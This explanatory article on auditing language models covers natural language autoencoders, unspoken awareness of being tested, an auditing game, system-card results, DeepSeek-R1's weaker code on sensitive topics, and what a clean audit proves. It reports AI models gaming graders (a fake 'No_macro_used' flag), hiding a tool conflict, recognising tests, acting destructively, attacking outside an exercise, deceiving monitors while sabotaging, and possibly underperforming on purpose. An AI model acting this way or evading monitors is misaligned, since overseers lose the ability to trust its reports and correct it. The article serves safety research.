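Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the tool from two language models. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector *h*, from one position and one layer, and writes a short description *z*. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the error of this round trip:

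$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

AR is the reconstructor and *h̄* is the average activation. FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect.

1. The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and guesses what a language model would be representing there. Fine-tuning on these guesses gives both models a start, with an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
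2. The verbaliser then writes new descriptions of activations, and reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector accurately.
3. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far.

The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, and some early runs without the first step produced garbled text that still reconstructed well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for hidden codes in the descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

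An auditor has to ask an activation oracle a question, and the question can lead it to give a plausible guess. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question, so an auditor can use it before she has a theory. Neither tool can show which attention head brought information to a position, or why.

### What the descriptions revealed in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions presented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the user mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each switching to a different language. The descriptions repeatedly named the reply's language well before it appeared, and rarely named another foreign language.

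This pattern made the researchers suspect that some training examples were faulty, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is their most convincing case because the tool led to a specific prediction that they could check without it.

In another case, which involved attention directly, the researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had computed 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the position where it gave the answer, which the researchers read as a sign that it had detected the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

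They checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, well before the tool ran. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to the tool's output, but more strongly to this earlier result. The graph supports the explanation, but the researchers did not break the attention down by head or explain why more of it went to the earlier result. QK attribution could address that, and in this case an auditor would already have the prompt she needs.

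Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, cheated on a task during training. The task forbade macros, but the model used one and set a variable named `No_macro_used=True`. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

To test whether descriptions like these correspond to anything that affects behaviour, the researchers edited them. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

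$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The constant α sets the strength of the change. In one test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions increased the share of odd answers more than a random change of the same kind did. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a simpler test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

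### Checking for unspoken awareness of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Auditors can spot this when the model mentions its suspicion, but it may not mention it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and it declined. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions called the scenario constructed and manipulative.

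Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect its belief and tested whether the measurement changed in the expected direction. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the replies and had a language model grade the descriptions. They flagged a transcript if at least one description clearly referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

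- **Tests against real use.** The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
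- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed level on all of them, though several of the differences were within noise.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. On conversations from users who agreed to share their data, the rate was below 1%.

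These checks are more reliable for comparing tests than for estimating any single percentage. If a grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measured rate can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the model's suspicions appeared more often in its replies than in the descriptions, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a stated suspicion often did not mention it.

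### A test with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in reward models. The investigator agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original auditing game. To win, the agent had to show that the target model knew its odd behaviors exploited documented errors in reward models.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In the original game, the only human team without access to the training data failed. A typical winning agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the reply, and found the habit labelled as a known reward-model bias.

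Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder, used for comparison, on general text that did not include the fictional documents about the biases. The autoencoder had features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the target, so it already contained whatever the target had learned. An auditor with the weights of a suspect model could likewise start an NLA as a copy of that model.

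The win rates need some caution. The researchers changed the grading rules from an earlier study to count evidence from the model's internals, and they tuned the new rules on 22 reports they had graded by hand. They considered the old rules unfair to such evidence, but the change favours the kind of tool they were testing. The results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. The researchers knew which layer was better from earlier work on the same model, which an auditor of a new model would not have.

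The NLA gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the fictional documents almost at once. Agents did worse when they had access to all the training data, because they looked mainly at data from the later stages of training and missed the documents.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. According to the summary of the results in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible for Opus 4.6, but only 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean royal records might name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring positions. They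 found that recurring claims were more often true, but could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether this also holds for claims about the model's reasoning.

The outside study tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses. Its researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, including one that started from deliberately false guesses by Claude. That version reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the normal version's 0.70, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. In the normal version, reinforcement learning reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

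A good reconstruction therefore does not mean that the description is true. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that token still reached 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims despite a lower FVE, so the failure may be less severe in larger models. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about experiments on one model, proposes rewarding the verbaliser for names that appear in the text.

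The tool also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical, so auditors must choose which parts of them to read.

They raise another limitation that matters more for backdoors. A model may be unable to put its own trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it in the activations. If so, a verbaliser that began as a copy of the model might never mention the trigger. They did not test their tool on a backdoor with a secret phrase.

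### What the system cards report

Developers usually publish audit results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's tools for auditing Opus 4.6 included activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features, according to its system card. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used autoencoder features to flag suspicious transcripts from training, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that model's card. In the same audit, Anthropic derived vectors for emotions from stories about characters who feel them. The model took destructive actions more often when steered towards positive emotions and less often when steered towards negative ones.

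Two later findings show what such methods can add to a test of behaviour. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, and the model became more deceptive. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it represented those actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Someone who saw only the actions could have mistaken them for carelessness.

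OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on the model's behavior and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and reports no analysis of attention heads. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did use "probes" to identify refusals in capability tests, according to a passage from the card quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, but the passage doesn't specify what the probes read.

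The chain of thought has become a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI asked its models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to around 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage a task, the model sometimes deceived even a monitor that could read both its reasoning and its actions. Astra did not seem able to disguise reasoning that it needed for a task, but it can now do more without writing out any reasoning.

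OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The system card lists activation monitoring as one option OpenAI is investigating.

### What outside auditors could see

Two outside organisations tested Astra's alignment before its release. Apollo Research had three days and could read the model's chain of thought for two of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. The number fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

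This kind of access lets auditors check how a model behaves in situations they invent, and whether its written reasoning explains the behaviour. OpenAI's account of the two evaluations does not mention access to activations or weights, which auditors would need to analyse attention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for several models with public weights, along with the NLA training code.

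### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, wrote less secure code when the prompt contained certain words unrelated to the programming. Its researchers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of context, such as who the code was for and where they were, and ran every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 runs. Without added context, 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike saw similar problems with other subjects that are politically sensitive in China, including the Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

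This behavior resembles the *Sleeper Agents* task in which a date in the prompt led to insecure code, but the effect is much weaker. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no trigger and in 27.2% of the Tibet cases. That 1.4-fold increase falls short of the doubling that Microsoft's scanner requires. The Tibet figure is also one of the largest among many combinations, and selecting the largest of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect.

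The flaws may have arisen without an attacker. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with these subjects, which affected its code as a side effect. The TrojAI programme would call such an unintended shortcut a natural trojan. No one can tell from the replies alone whether the cause was accidental or deliberate, because both would produce the same statistics. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data or from the people who chose it.

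White-box work could still narrow down what causes the effect. The weights are public and the triggering words are known, so researchers could compare prompts that differ only in the place name and trace how attention carries that name to the positions where the model writes the code. They could also test whether the effect was present before the model's political training, if they could obtain a suitable earlier version.

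### How much to conclude from finding nothing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. What such a result is worth depends on how likely the audit was to find a problem that existed. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has some hidden behaviour, and *d* the chance that the audit would detect it. Leaving out false alarms, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is

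$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1 - p\,d}$$

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 90%, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 1%. If *d* is 15%, the best win rate for agents with an NLA and no training data, the probability falls only to 8.6%. Running many agents helps if their chances of detection are independent, but agents built on the same model probably overlook the same things.

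Researchers can measure *d* for a planted behaviour by counting how often auditors find it. For a released model, they have to use a figure from planted cases without knowing whether it applies. That figure could be far too high for a behaviour that arose naturally or a backdoor with a rare trigger.

The model itself may also lower *d*. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. OpenAI reports in the card that, because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A model could also underperform on purpose. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's view that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

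The people and tools that audit a model can share its blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that most of the evaluators in that audit belonged to the target's model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The NLA studies have a similar weakness because Claude models wrote the initial guesses, graded the descriptions and judged the final reports. The faulty training examples behind the language switching are more persuasive because people could find and read them without relying on a model's judgement.
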